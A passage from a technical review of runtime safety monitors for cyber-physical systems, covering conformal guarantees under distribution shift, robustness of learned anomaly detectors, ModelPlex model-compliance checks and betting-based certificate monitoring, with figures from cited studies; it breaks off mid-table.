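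In some learned models, training rather than a designer determines which variables are left out. A world model is a network that compresses past observations into an internal state and uses that state to predict the consequences of actions. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that this state can contain enough information for the task but not for safety. For example, a delivery robot trained to find short routes may not track the weight of its load, which matters little for choosing a route but affects its stopping distance.

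### No formula for a pedestrian

A sensor can measure the distance in the rule G (gap > 2), but to check "Do not hit a pedestrian", software has to recognise pedestrians in images. No formula separates the images that contain a pedestrian from those that don't, so engineers label examples and train a detector on them. They can't prove that the detector is correct for all other images. A proof about the whole car therefore has to assume that the detector misses pedestrians no more often than some stated rate.

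That rate is itself an estimate. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, group driving images by conditions such as weather, type of scene, time of day and contrast, then count the share γ of images in each group that the perception software gets wrong. To allow for sampling error, they add

Δ = v √(γ(1 − γ)/n),

where n is the number of images in the group and v is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the software gets 1% of 1,000 images wrong, the upper limit is 1.6%. With the same error rate in only 100 images, it is 3%. Rare conditions, such as fog at night, thus have the least certain error rates.

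The formula also fails when there are no errors, because it gives a margin of zero even for a small group. For 100 independent images without an error, an exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 3% on the error rate.

Images from the same drive aren't independent either. A detector that misses someone in a dark coat in one image will probably miss them again in the next. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of images, independent misses would make the chance of missing the same person ten times in a row 10⁻²⁰, but the true chance could be much closer to 1%.

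Runtime assurance avoids this problem for learned controllers but not for perception, because the decision module itself needs to know where the pedestrian is.

One alternative is to learn the safety value directly from images, as Feng, Sahin and colleagues did for a model racing car. Their network receives an overhead image of 128 × 128 pixels, more than 16,000 numbers. In 50 simulated trials of 40 seconds each, the car had no collisions, while the same controller without the safety filter crashed in about half its trials. The network can't be compared with an exact solution, so the evidence has to come from the trials. If the trials were independent, they show with 95% confidence only that the car crashes in fewer than about 6% of such trials.

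### Many assumptions at once

A guarantee for a complete car needs assumptions about the brakes, the road, the sensors, the detector, the computer's timing and other drivers. If ten assumptions are independent and each holds 99% of the time, all ten hold together

0.99¹⁰ = 90.4%

of the time. To get back to 99%, each would have to hold 99.9% of the time.

Whether the failures are independent makes little difference to the worst case. All ten assumptions would hold at least 90% of the time even if the failures never overlapped, and 99% of the time if they always coincided. Real failures often coincide. Snow, for example, reduces grip, hides lane markings and covers sensors. This overlap increases the share of time that all the assumptions hold, but it also means the car loses several protections at once, in conditions that are already dangerous. Some monitors estimate the probability that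 all the assumptions currently hold.

Li and colleagues examined which assumptions researchers actually make. Their survey, from November 2025, covers 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance. They extracted 423 assumptions, about four per paper, and 321 guarantees. They then gave each assumption one or more of 14 labels, in four categories:

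| Category | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% |
| External constraints, such as the environment and other people | 19.0% |
| Physical conditions, including actuators, timing and starting states | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

The most common label, at 35.5%, was for the chosen mathematical simplification of the system, followed by assumptions that the model matches the real system, at 14.3%. Safety was the most common type of guarantee.

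Li and colleagues found that papers often leave sensing and perception assumptions vague or unstated, even where safety depends on them. They cite a 2021 paper by Yang and Ozay as a good example of a clearly stated assumption. Its safety guarantee requires that no more than k of any m consecutive measurements go missing, which an engineer can check on a real sensor. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were also rare, and most concerned properties set during training, such as a limit on how fast the output can change. Many safety guarantees also held only for particular starting states.

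Some of these shares reflect how Li and colleagues chose and labelled the papers. They left out research on human interaction, real-time scheduling and security, which partly explains the low counts for human behaviour and timing. They also warn that some assumptions labelled as mathematical simplification may have belonged under narrower labels, such as sensing.

A survey of papers can't show what the makers of deployed systems assume or check. A paper may omit a sensor assumption because of a page limit, while a manufacturer records it in an internal safety document. A published assumption may also never have been tested on a real machine. Li and colleagues recommend expert interviews and studies of engineering documents to find out. Their survey also counts how often researchers make an assumption, not how often it fails in operation, so it provides no measured figure to replace the illustrative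 99%.

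## When do learned monitors miss hazards or raise false alarms?

Learned monitors rely on operation resembling the runs they were trained on. Researchers have tested how they perform under changed conditions, disturbed inputs and faults absent from the training data. Even when operation does resemble the training runs, a monitor can miss hazards because they are rare.

### An average that leaves out the hazards

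A 95% conformal guarantee is an average over all runs, so a monitor can meet it and still miss every hazard if no more than 5% of runs are hazardous. If 20 patients use a monitor equally often, it can also meet the guarantee while failing in every run for one of them. This is a risk whenever engineers learn one threshold from a whole population.

Zhao and colleagues describe a partial remedy that adapts the margin to the situation. A second predictor estimates the likely size of the forecast error, and the monitor multiplies this estimate by a constant derived from the held-out runs. If the constant is 2, an expected error of 0.5 m on an empty road gives a margin of 1 m, and an expected error of 3 m in dense traffic gives a margin of 6 m. But the 95% is still an average over all runs. If the second predictor underestimates the error in rare situations, the margin will be too small there.

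Engineers can limit missed hazards directly by calibrating the monitor on hazardous runs alone. For example, they can take 19 held-out runs that ended in a collision and find the largest gap the predictor forecast for any of them. A new hazardous run of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so its forecast has a 95% chance of being no larger than that gap. A monitor that raises an alarm for every forecast up to that value will therefore miss at most 5% of hazards on average.

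This can cause many false alarms and require a lot of data. If the predictor was badly wrong about one of the 19 hazardous runs and forecast a gap of 30 m, the monitor has to raise an alarm whenever the forecast is 30 m or less, even if most runs with such forecasts are safe. Collecting 19 hazardous runs takes about 380 runs if 5% are hazardous, and about 190,000 if one in 10,000 is.

The same shortage limits what a test can show. If a monitor catches n independent hazards without a miss, the 95% upper limit on the share p that it misses follows from the formula used earlier for simulated runs without a failure:

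(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Only hazardous runs count towards n. A monitor that caught all 50 hazards in a test of 1,000 runs could still miss up to about 6% of hazards, and the 950 safe runs do nothing to lower that figure. Bringing the limit down to 1% takes 299 hazards without a miss, or about three million ordinary runs if one in 10,000 is hazardous. Injecting faults produces hazards much faster, but the limit then applies only to hazards like the injected ones.

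### When operation differs from the data

The size of a distribution shift directly affects a conformal guarantee. One measure of the shift is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If 10% of the held-out runs and 20% of the runs in operation are on wet roads, and nothing else has changed, the distance is 0.10.

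The prediction error staying within the margin is also an event, so its probability can fall by at most 0.10, from 95% to 85%. The actual loss depends on which runs have changed. If the margin always covers the error on dry roads and covers it half the time on wet ones, coverage falls from 95% to 90% when the share of wet runs rises from 10% to 20%. Coverage falls to 85% if a tenth of the runs, all previously covered, now take place on ice, where the margin always fails.

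A shift in the data therefore undermines a statistical guarantee, just as a wet road undermines the braking proof. To address this, the designer assumes a maximum shift and proves coverage for all conditions within it, much as one would assume a minimum braking force in the braking proof.

Zhao and colleagues call this robust conformal prediction. For a total variation distance of at most ε, their method amounts to taking a higher place in the ranking of the k held-out scores:

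p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉.

With 99 held-out runs and an error level δ of 5%, allowing for a shift of ε = 0.03 raises the margin from the 95th smallest score to the 98th. It also raises the minimum number of held-out runs from 19 to 49. That minimum grows without limit as ε approaches 0.05, and no finite margin exists once ε reaches 0.05. For a shift of 0.10, the designer has to settle for a guarantee below 90%.

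The correction widens the margin. For example, if a predictor's only error is random noise with a standard deviation of 3 ft, a margin of 2.5 ft covers 80% of cases. If the standard deviation rises to 3.5 ft, a shift with a total variation distance of 0.074, the same margin covers only 76%. The corrected margin is 3.4 ft, more than a third wider, and covers 84%. This exceeds the 80% target because the correction also allows for shifts of the same size that would reduce coverage more.

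In their first test, Zhao and colleagues added random noise at these two levels to the altitude of one simulated F-16 flight at every step, with the smaller standard deviation in the held-out runs and the larger one in the test runs. The monitor forecast the next five steps, and the estimated shift was 0.142. In 50 repetitions, this monitor reached its target of 80% coverage only with the corrected margin. More cautious versions, which put a margin around each predicted state or each part of the specification, met the target even without the correction. Excess caution in one part of a monitor can therefore make up for a shift that its designers overlooked.

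The shifts in these experiments look small to a person. In a second test, a simulated robot arm picked up a box from a random point in a 20 cm square, and the test runs moved the square by 1 cm along both axes. The old and new squares overlap by 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of their area, so the total variation distance between the starting positions is already 0.0975. The prediction scores can shift less than the runs behind them, and Zhao and colleagues estimated a shift of 0.051 for the scores used in their most direct monitor. That shift was manageable with their target of 80% but would have been slightly too large for a target of 95%.

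*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to simulated drone swarms flying among 14 obstacles. The only change was a reduction in the drones' reference speed from 6 to 5.9, which produced an estimated shift of 0.172 for a specification about one drone's flight. The target coverage was 80%, and the corrected coverage for this specification centred above it. For a specification that also required a working communication link, coverage without the correction fell below 80%.

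In another comparison, the corrected margins were meant to cover 70% of runs. They covered 78%, 69% and 87% of 100 test runs with three different predictors, and the shortfall at 69% could easily be due to chance. The 87% came from the least accurate predictor, so high coverage does not mean that a monitor is useful. The more cautious versions covered all 100 runs with every predictor, but margins that wide are likely to cause many false alarms.

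The hardest part is choosing ε. In both papers, the researchers estimated the shift by comparing hundreds of runs from the old conditions with hundreds from the new ones. This is a fair way to check the mathematics, but an engineer who already had that many runs from the new conditions could use them as held-out runs and would not need the correction. Without those runs, ε is an assumption, and both papers describe it as a parameter to tune. ε is also harder to judge than a limit on braking, because an engineer can measure a car's deceleration on a wet road but cannot measure the total variation distance between last year's traffic and next year's.

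### Noise and deliberate changes to the inputs

A monitor can receive bad readings even when conditions haven't changed. In *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022) tested monitors for two simulated artificial pancreas systems against ordinary noise and, separately, deliberate tampering. The networks were small and the results are several years old.

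They compared a simple network with a recurrent one that read the last 30 minutes of data. They also trained a version of each with an extra penalty for disagreeing with medical safety rules, such as the rule that a pump must stop delivering insulin when blood glucose is below 70 mg/dL. On clean data, the F1 scores were:

| Monitor | OpenAPS controller | Basal-bolus controller |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.73 | 0.56 |
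| Simple network | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Simple network trained with rules | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Recurrent network | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Recurrent network trained with rules | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Zhou and colleagues imitated sensor noise by adding random errors with standard deviations of 0.1 to 1 times that of the data. With the OpenAPS controller, the F1 score of the recurrent network, which was the most accurate monitor on clean data, fell by 36.8%, while that of the simple network fell by 9.1%. They attribute the larger drop to the recurrent network's memory, since noise in earlier readings affects it as well as noise in the current one.

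With the other controller, the simple network's F1 score rose as the noise increased. The network had been missing many hazards, and the noise made it raise many more alarms, so it caught more hazards but also raised more false alarms. A single score such as F1 may not show this kind of change.

The deliberate tampering used the fast gradient sign method. This method calculates how the network's error would respond to a small change in each input, then moves every input by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the error. In one example, the monitor rated a command to leave the insulin dose unchanged as unsafe with 93.4% confidence. After a tiny change to the inputs, it rated the same command as safe with 99.98% confidence.

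This attack requires full access to the network. An attacker without it can train a substitute network on the monitor's inputs and outputs, work out the changes using the substitute, and apply them to the original. This second attack changed at most 23% of the recurrent network's verdicts, less than half the figure for the attack with full access, and had little effect on the other networks.

Training with the rules made the monitors more robust. Zhou and colleagues disturbed the inputs and measured the share of verdicts that changed, which the rules reduced on average by up to 22.2% for noise and up to 54.2% for the attack with full access. This share measures stability, not correctness, so a monitor that always gave the same verdict would score perfectly. But the F1 scores also fell less under both kinds of disturbance. The rules did lower the recurrent network's F1 score on clean data,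 so whether they are worthwhile depends on how clean the inputs will be.

### Faults that the training data did not contain

A monitor may also encounter a kind of fault that its designers never recorded. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) tested this case in *A False Sense of Security?*, using three classifiers that detect cyberattacks on a small gas pipeline system. The data contained 35 types of attack in seven categories. Tests usually include examples of every type in the training data, but the researchers removed one category at a time and measured how many of its attack messages the classifiers still detected.

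A random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) caught 97.8% of the messages in one attack category, which changes the controller's parameters, when it had trained on examples of that category, and 2.2% when it hadn't. For attacks that switch devices to a different state, a recurrent network's detection rate likewise fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. But both classifiers still recognised nearly all the messages in a category that uses illegitimate function codes, even though they had never seen one.

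The classifiers sometimes missed new attacks that resembled ones they had trained on. Three attack types send random pressure readings. Two send values such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, which no real pipeline would produce, and the classifiers caught these without training on them. The third stays mostly within the normal range, with values such as 7.52, and detection dropped sharply when the classifiers had not trained on it. The share of alarms that were correct hardly changed in any test, so an operator who looked only at alarms would have had no sign of the missed attacks.

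Monitors that learn only from normal operation do not need examples of attacks. Researchers often test them on the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working purification plant that treats about 19 litres of water a minute. Its 2015 recording covers seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks.

Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, trained a network to reproduce normal readings from the plant's 51 sensors and actuators while learning how these influence each other. They compared it with simpler networks on the 36 attacks that had a physical effect:

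| Monitor | F1 score | False-alarm rate | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.3% | 5 |
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.71 | 1.6% | 6 |
| Graph network | 0.77 | 0.4% | 15 |
| Graph network with conformal threshold | 0.03 | 0.1% | 20 |

The last monitor found the most attacks but had by far the worst F1 score. The score is based on individual time windows, and one very long attack accounts for much of the attack data. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) mentions a disruption of the filtration stage that lasted 10 hours. Koistinen and colleagues put the longest attack's share of the attack data at over 40% in one passage and about 60% in another. At 60%, a monitor that detected this attack perfectly, missed all the others and raised no false alarms would have an F1 score of 0.75. The conformal version raises an alarm only when the error rises sharply from one 10-second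 window to the next, so it scores badly because it marks just a few windows of each attack.

Other work confirms that the choice of measure matters. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the ranking of detectors changed with the metric and the test procedure. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* describes a comparison of methods for preparing sensor data, in which one method had the best accuracy, another the best recall, and a third the best combined score for timing and detection. A plant operator choosing a product usually doesn't know which measure the vendor optimised.

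Even the graph network with the conformal threshold missed 16 of the 36 attacks. In one missed attack, the attacker made a tank's level reading rise by 1 mm every second so that the tank would run dry. A threshold on sudden rises misses this kind of slow drift, as does a residual test based on equations. Some alarms came late. In a 16-minute attack on a pressure sensor, the alarm sounded after 14 minutes.

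The false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also too high for a real plant. A monitor that makes a decision every 10 seconds would raise a false alarm about every three hours. Koistinen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that even one every six months may be too many, which requires a rate below one in a million. Setting a conformal threshold for one in a million takes 999,999 held-out windows, or 116 days of normal operation. They held out a tenth of their data to set the threshold, so with the same split they would need more than three years of recordings.

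*GeCos Replacing Experts* presents a detector that derives readable models of normal behaviour from past process data. In the paper's tests, the detector performed as well as rules written by experts, so experts may not have to write every rule themselves.

A recording that long would create another problem, because the plant would change during it. Koistinen and colleagues applied their 2015 monitor to normal operation recorded in 2017. The false-alarm rate rose to about 1%, or three to four false alarms an hour, with the same few sensors repeatedly setting off the alarm. Recalculating the threshold with the 2017 data brought the rate back down on recordings from 2019, but the monitor no longer detected attacks effectively. Retraining the whole network on the 2017 data had the same result.

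The conformal threshold partly explains this, because it limits only false alarms, and new normal data can restore that limit. Koistinen and colleagues suspect that the plant's configuration changed between the recordings, which would alter how both attacks and normal operation look. The evidence for the loss of detection is thin, since the two 2019 recordings last only about four hours each and contain five or six attacks on the physical process. But it shows why a low false-alarm rate does not establish that an old monitor still works.

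## Can a monitor notice that its own model no longer fits?

A monitor can often detect that its model no longer fits, but only after the mismatch has affected its readings. The residual tests described earlier are a simple way to do this, but they don't show whether a safety proof still applies. Two other methods test conditions that the proof depends on. One checks whether each pair of readings could have come from the model used in the proof. The other checks whether a barrier certificate, the function that bounds the probability of harm, still behaves as its proof requires.

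### Turning a proof into a check

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) explains the first method with a water tank that contains x litres and can hold at most m. A controller sets the flow f, between −1 (draining) and 1 litre a second, and runs again within ε seconds. It may never choose a flow above (m − x)/ε, so the tank can't overflow before the controller runs again. A proof shows that x stays between 0 and m in every run of this model.

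ModelPlex turns the model into a check on two successive observations. If x is the first amount, x⁺ the next one, and t the time between them, the pair fits the model when

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε,

x⁺ = x + f t,

x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε.

The first line covers the controller, the second the physics, and the third the timing and the constraint that the amount in the tank can't be negative.

Writing such conditions by hand is error-prone, so a theorem prover derives them. It starts from the statement "some run of the model leads from the first observation to the second" and simplifies it. It replaces controller choices with inequalities and differential equations with their solutions, and removes anything that is always true. During operation, the monitor evaluates the remaining arithmetic using the actual readings. For models of a water tank, a cruise control, a ground robot and a speed-limit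 system, the faster of two procedures generated the check on the controller in 0.3 to 23.4 seconds. The finished checks contained only 12 to 163 arithmetic, comparison and logical operations.

Each observation ends one pair and begins the next, so if every pair fits the model, the whole sequence is one of its runs and the proof applies to it.

If a pair doesn't fit, a fallback covered by the proof takes over. Mitsch and Platzer simulated this with a tank that holds 1 litre and a controller that runs every 2 seconds. After 4 seconds the controller commanded too much inflow. The check on the controller rejected the command before it took effect, and the fallback drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, an extra 0.05 litres a second flowed in. The controller had done nothing wrong, so a check on its commands alone would have missed the extra inflow. The check on the physics detected it at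 14 seconds, when the tank held 0.1 litres more than predicted.

### What happens before the alarm

Those 0.1 litres were already in the tank when the alarm came. The tank stayed below its limit because the controller had chosen a low flow. Suppose instead the tank had held 0.5 litres and the controller had chosen the highest flow the model allows, (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 litres a second. With the extra inflow, the tank would have reached 0.5 + 2 × 0.30 = 1.1 litres and overflowed before the next reading.

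To prevent this, ModelPlex adds a third check, which looks ahead to the next reading and assumes that the real flow may differ from the commanded one by up to δ. For the tank, the condition becomes

f ≤ (m − x)/ε − δ.

With δ = 0.05, the highest permitted flow falls from 0.25 to 0.20, and the tank can't overflow before the monitor can detect the error.

The guarantee now depends on δ. An engineer has to supply it, as with the worst-case braking force, and the monitor can't confirm it in advance. Mitsch and Platzer state that no controller can ensure safety if the deviation between two readings has no limit. Without a limit, their checks still detect a mismatch at the next reading, but the fallback can't guarantee safety after that.

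The original model no longer has to be right for the whole run, because the deviation has to stay within δ only until the next check, after which the fallback takes over. But the fallback also has to work in the changed conditions. Draining 1 litre a second easily offsets an extra inflow of 0.05 litres a second, but not a burst pipe that adds 1.5.

A mismatch can also stay hidden until the system does something that depends on the wrong part of the model. The monitor in the earlier car assumes braking at 8 m/s² when the road allows only 5 m/s². While the car cruises at a steady speed, every pair of readings fits the model. The first hard braking reveals the error after 0.1 s, when the car should have slowed by 0.8 m/s but has slowed by only 0.5 m/s. By then the car is about 23 m from the obstacle and needs about 38 m to stop. The fallback can't brake any harder than the road allows, so the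 car still hits the obstacle at about 44 km/h.

A monitor has to discard a bad command before the system carries it out, because it can't undo a physical action. A program can stop when it detects an error and let other software handle it, but a car keeps moving when its computer stops.

### Noisy readings and slow drift

The condition x⁺ = x + f t would fail at almost every reading of a real sensor. The 2016 method already allows for uncertainty by including it in the model. In 2018, Mitsch and Platzer extended the method to cases where the monitor never observes the true value. They assume that each reading is within Δ of the true value. The monitor then accepts a pair of readings if the model allows a transition from some value within Δ of the first reading to some value within Δ of the second. The proof also has to show that the controller is safe for every true value within Δ of the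 reading.

In one example, an aircraft avoids another that flies at a constant speed of 0.5 in the model's units. A sensor measures that speed to within Δ = 0.1, so two readings of the same speed can differ by 0.2, and the monitor has to accept any change up to that size. If it compares only successive readings, small changes can add up. Over n steps, the true value can move up to 2Δ(n + 1) away from the model's prediction without an alarm. After ten steps this is 2.2, more than four times the aircraft's actual speed.

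To detect such drift, the extended monitor keeps a range of true values that fit all the readings so far. Suppose the reading rises by 0.06 at each step:

| Reading | True speed according to this reading | True speed according to all readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.56 | 0.46 to 0.66 | 0.46 to 0.60 |
| 0.62 | 0.52 to 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.60 |
| 0.68 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 0.58 to 0.60 |
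| 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.84 | none |

After the fifth reading, no constant speed fits all five, so the monitor raises an alarm. A monitor that compared only successive readings would never raise one, because each reading differs from the previous one by far less than 0.2.

Neither version detects a sensor that has been wrong by the same amount from the start. If it always reads 0.3 too low, its readings are still consistent with one another and with a constant speed. The guarantee excludes this case by assuming that the sensor works to specification. Variables without a sensor cause a similar problem, because the monitor accepts the readings if any permitted value of the missing variable would explain them, even if that value is not the true one.

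In simulations with perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With noisy sensors, they raised false alarms in about 2% of normal steps for the train, 7% for the water tank and 19% for the aircraft. For the tank, about 6% of the steps the monitor accepted were deviations.

A model that fits too loosely or too rarely also limits what the method can do in practice. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a learned controller for a simulated car, with a safety mechanism meant to act only while observations match the model. The simulator and the model differed so much that the mechanism would have been switched off in most situations. The researchers therefore relaxed the check to test only whether the car was in a state that is safe according to the proof. The relaxed check keeps the mechanism running but no longer tests whether the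 car moves as the proof assumes. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) links a verified abstract model to Autoware, an open-source driving system, and uses simulation to examine which tolerances the software meets.

### Betting against a certificate

ModelPlex can detect a wrong model when the monitor observes something the model rules out. A model with random disturbances may rule out very little. In the earlier example of a drone near a wall, the certificate assumes a gust probability of 0.3 per second. If the real probability rises to 0.5, each step is still possible under the model, so a monitor needs many steps to detect that gusts have become more frequent.

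Cao and colleagues collect this evidence in a score. Recall that a certificate B must not rise on average from one step to the next. The score starts at 1. If B changes by δ in a step (δ here is a change in B, not a limit on the flow), then

new score = old score × (1 + λδ),

where λ ≥ 0 is a stake that the monitor sets before the next reading arrives. A rise in B increases the score and a fall reduces it. The alarm comes when the score reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

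If the certificate is valid, the average of δ is zero or less, so the score doesn't grow on average. It behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair or favors the house. Suppose the gambler starts with 1 euro and stops after reaching 20 euros, which happens with probability q. The average outcome is at least 20q, but it can't exceed the original 1 euro, so q is at most 1/20. The monitor therefore raises a false alarm in at most 5% of runs, even though it checks the score after every step. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate, repeated at every step, would raise false alarms far more often.

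With λ = 2, each rise of 0.1 in B multiplies the score by 1.2, so steady rises of that size trigger the alarm after 17 steps. Rises of 0.02 trigger it after 77. This arithmetic is simplified, because the actual method caps λ at 1/B to keep the score from becoming negative. In both cases B would also pass 1 before the alarm, and the certificate gives no guarantee from that level on.

The drone gives a more realistic example. Each gust towards the wall multiplies B by 7/3, and each metre away multiplies it by 3/7. With λ = 1/(2B), the score is multiplied by 5/3 after a gust and by 5/7 otherwise. If gusts have probability 0.3, as the certificate assumes, the average factor is

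0.3 × 5/3 + 0.7 × 5/7 = 1.

If the probability is 0.5, one gust and one step away together multiply the score by 25/21, or about 1.19. The score then typically reaches 20 after about 34 seconds. A drone that starts 5 m from the wall has about a 40% chance of hitting it within that time. The method limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, but it doesn't limit the chance of a missed hazard.

Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the gust probability rises only to 0.35, detection takes about 520 seconds even with the best λ. The delay matters less here because the drone's risk of ever hitting the wall is still only 4.5%.

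The best stake depends on the new gust probability, which is unknown, so the monitor can't calculate it. Cao and colleagues instead adjust the stake, λ, according to recent changes in B, giving more weight to the latest ones. The stake increases if B has mostly been rising and is zero if B has mostly been falling, so in that case the score doesn't change. The bound on false alarms holds for any such rule that uses only past readings.

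A simpler rule sets λ = 1/B, which makes the score equal to B divided by its starting value. An alarm at 20 requires B to grow twentyfold. For a drone that starts 3 m from the wall, B starts at 0.079 and would need to reach 1.57. B is only 1 at the wall, so the monitor could never raise an alarm, however strong the gusts.

### Tests with valid and invalid certificates

Cao and colleagues simulated two systems with valid certificates, using 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each. With α = 5% and a constant alarm threshold, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9% with the adaptive stake and 4.8% with the simpler rule. In one of the systems, neither rule raised any alarms.

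Adding a random push to the system from step 100 onwards made one certificate invalid. A calculation confirmed this, since at one state B is 0.199 but its expected value after the next step is 0.203. The other invalid certificate was a neural network trained on too few samples to satisfy the conditions everywhere. With the adaptive stake, the alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82% of starting states in the first system and 79% in the second. With the simpler rule, it exceeded 5% for only 18% and 24%, largely because many runs started with a high value of B.

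A system can stay safe even when its certificate is invalid. In the system with the added push, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but none of the runs became unsafe, with or without intervention. The alarms correctly indicated that the certificate was invalid, but they would ordinarily count as false alarms because there was no danger. In the system with the neural certificate, 42.9% of runs became unsafe. Stopping each run at the alarm reduced this to 22.7%, so the monitor failed to prevent more than half of the unsafe runs, because the alarm came too late or not at all. The evidence in this system took about 300 steps to reach the threshold, and a test limited to 100 steps produced no alarms.

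A run without an alarm doesn't show that the certificate is valid, since the system may never have visited the states where the certificate fails. The monitor also computes B from measured values, so a sensor error or a missing variable can make B appear steady while the danger grows. Cao and colleagues leave systems with hidden variables to future work.

The 5% applies to each run separately, so a robot that makes 100 runs a day could average up to five false alarms a day. To limit the chance of even one false alarm in 100 runs to 5%, the designer can divide α by 100, which raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000. For the drone with a gust probability of 0.5, the typical time to an alarm then grows from 34 to 87 seconds.

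### A robot arm that no longer follows its commands

The most practical test used π0.5, a pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The three simulated tasks were opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. Cao and colleagues trained one certificate for each task on 20 normal runs and counted a run as unsafe if the arm moved outside a box around its workspace. They then introduced six faults. Four rotated the movement commands by 90° to 180°, and one of these also ignored small commands. The other two pushed the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons.

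Without intervention, 83 of 180 faulty runs became unsafe. When an alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints, 19 did. In one run with the wine bottle, the alarm came at step 154, and without it the arm would have left the box at step 206. At 20 steps a second, that left 2.6 seconds to react.

This result depended on a threshold that was lower at the start of each run. At step t of a run with at most K steps, the monitor raised an alarm at a score of a^(K − t)/α, with α = 10%. Values of a below 1 favour early alarms and values above 1 favour late ones:

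| Alarm threshold | Upper bound on false alarms per run | Unsafe runs out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 83 |
| Rises from 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 19 |
| Constant at 10 | 10% | 40 |
| Falls from 546 to 10 | 10% | 65 |

Cao and colleagues prove that a threshold set in advance cannot avoid this trade-off. If the threshold is ever below 1/α, then for some system and some valid certificate, the monitor could raise false alarms in more than a fraction α of runs.

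The monitor raised no alarms in 30 fault-free runs, which rules out only false-alarm rates above about 10%, with 95% confidence. The theoretical bound applies only if the certificates were valid in normal operation, and the training didn't ensure that they were.

Most of the hazards the monitor missed developed quickly. In some runs the arm left the box after 35 to 39 steps, less than two seconds, before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence. But with a push of 10 newtons, the monitor stopped 15 of the 30 runs even though none would have become unsafe, and the number of completed tasks fell from 12 to 10.

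Stopping the arm doesn't repair it, so the researchers also used a few recorded runs with each fault to estimate how the arm now responded to commands, and corrected the commands accordingly. The arm then completed 101 of the 180 tasks instead of 12, and only one run became unsafe.

Other research groups are developing similar tests. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) also uses betting to bound false alarms from a single run, but for a wider family of certificates, including those for continuous-time systems. Its monitor can exploit similarities between neighbouring states to gather evidence faster. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) tests the probabilistic model instead of a certificate, so it can detect changes that leave the certificate intact. If gusts became rarer, for example, the drone's model would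 be wrong but its certificate would still hold.

### Comparing a device with its approved design

A monitor inside one device covers only what happens to that device. Manufacturers and regulators can also collect recordings from devices in use and compare them with the design the regulator approved. *Operational Data-Driven Feedback for Safety Evaluation of Agent-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) presents N-HyMn, a method for doing this. It uses recorded inputs and outputs to learn a hybrid automaton, a model with several operating modes, equations for each mode and rules for switching between them. Engineers can then compare the learned model with the manufacturer's full specification or, if none has been published, examine the learned model itself for possible safety failures.

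Researchers applied N-HyMn to the Medtronic MiniMed 670G, an insulin pump system that adjusts doses automatically. The method correctly recovered the specified behaviour. It also revealed that the system adapts itself in a way not explicitly declared in the certification documents at the US Food and Drug Administration. A proof or simulation based only on the declared design would therefore have covered a different controller from the one patients were using, though this finding doesn't show that the adaptation was harmful.

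Users can also depart from the approved design. Some automated insulin systems require patients to announce meals so that the pump can deliver extra insulin. If a patient forgets, the controller works as designed, but in a situation that its designers may not have tested. In *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) propose a personalised monitor for such cases. It uses a standard model of glucose and insulin to calculate how the two signals relate over time, turns the result into a greyscale image and classifies the image as "meal without insulin" or "no meal".

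Ngabonziza and colleagues took their data from an earlier study in which patients ate snacks without taking meal insulin. Only five patients had enough usable recordings, covering 55 snacks in total. The researchers turned these recordings into 1,555 images of each class, but images from the same snack are not independent, so the data are weak evidence of how the monitor would work for other people. They also point out that a faulty controller or pump can leave a patient without insulin after a meal. An alarm would therefore show that insulin is missing, but not whether the patient or the device is responsible.

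## How can models and data be combined in one monitor?

Most monitors in the previous section respond to a bad model by stopping the system or starting a fallback. Engineers can also use data to correct the model, to estimate how far to trust it, or to add protection that the model alone doesn't provide. Two such hybrids are formal rules with learned thresholds and Markov models with learned probability ranges. The five designs below use data for different parts of the monitor, so they keep different guarantees.

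| Learned part | Guarantee that survives | New assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A correction to the physical model | The system stays safe with a chosen probability | The missing force varies with the state in the way the learning method expects |
| The errors of the sensors and the state estimator | The estimated probability of safety is not too high | The estimator's probabilities match real frequencies, and the model is pessimistic |
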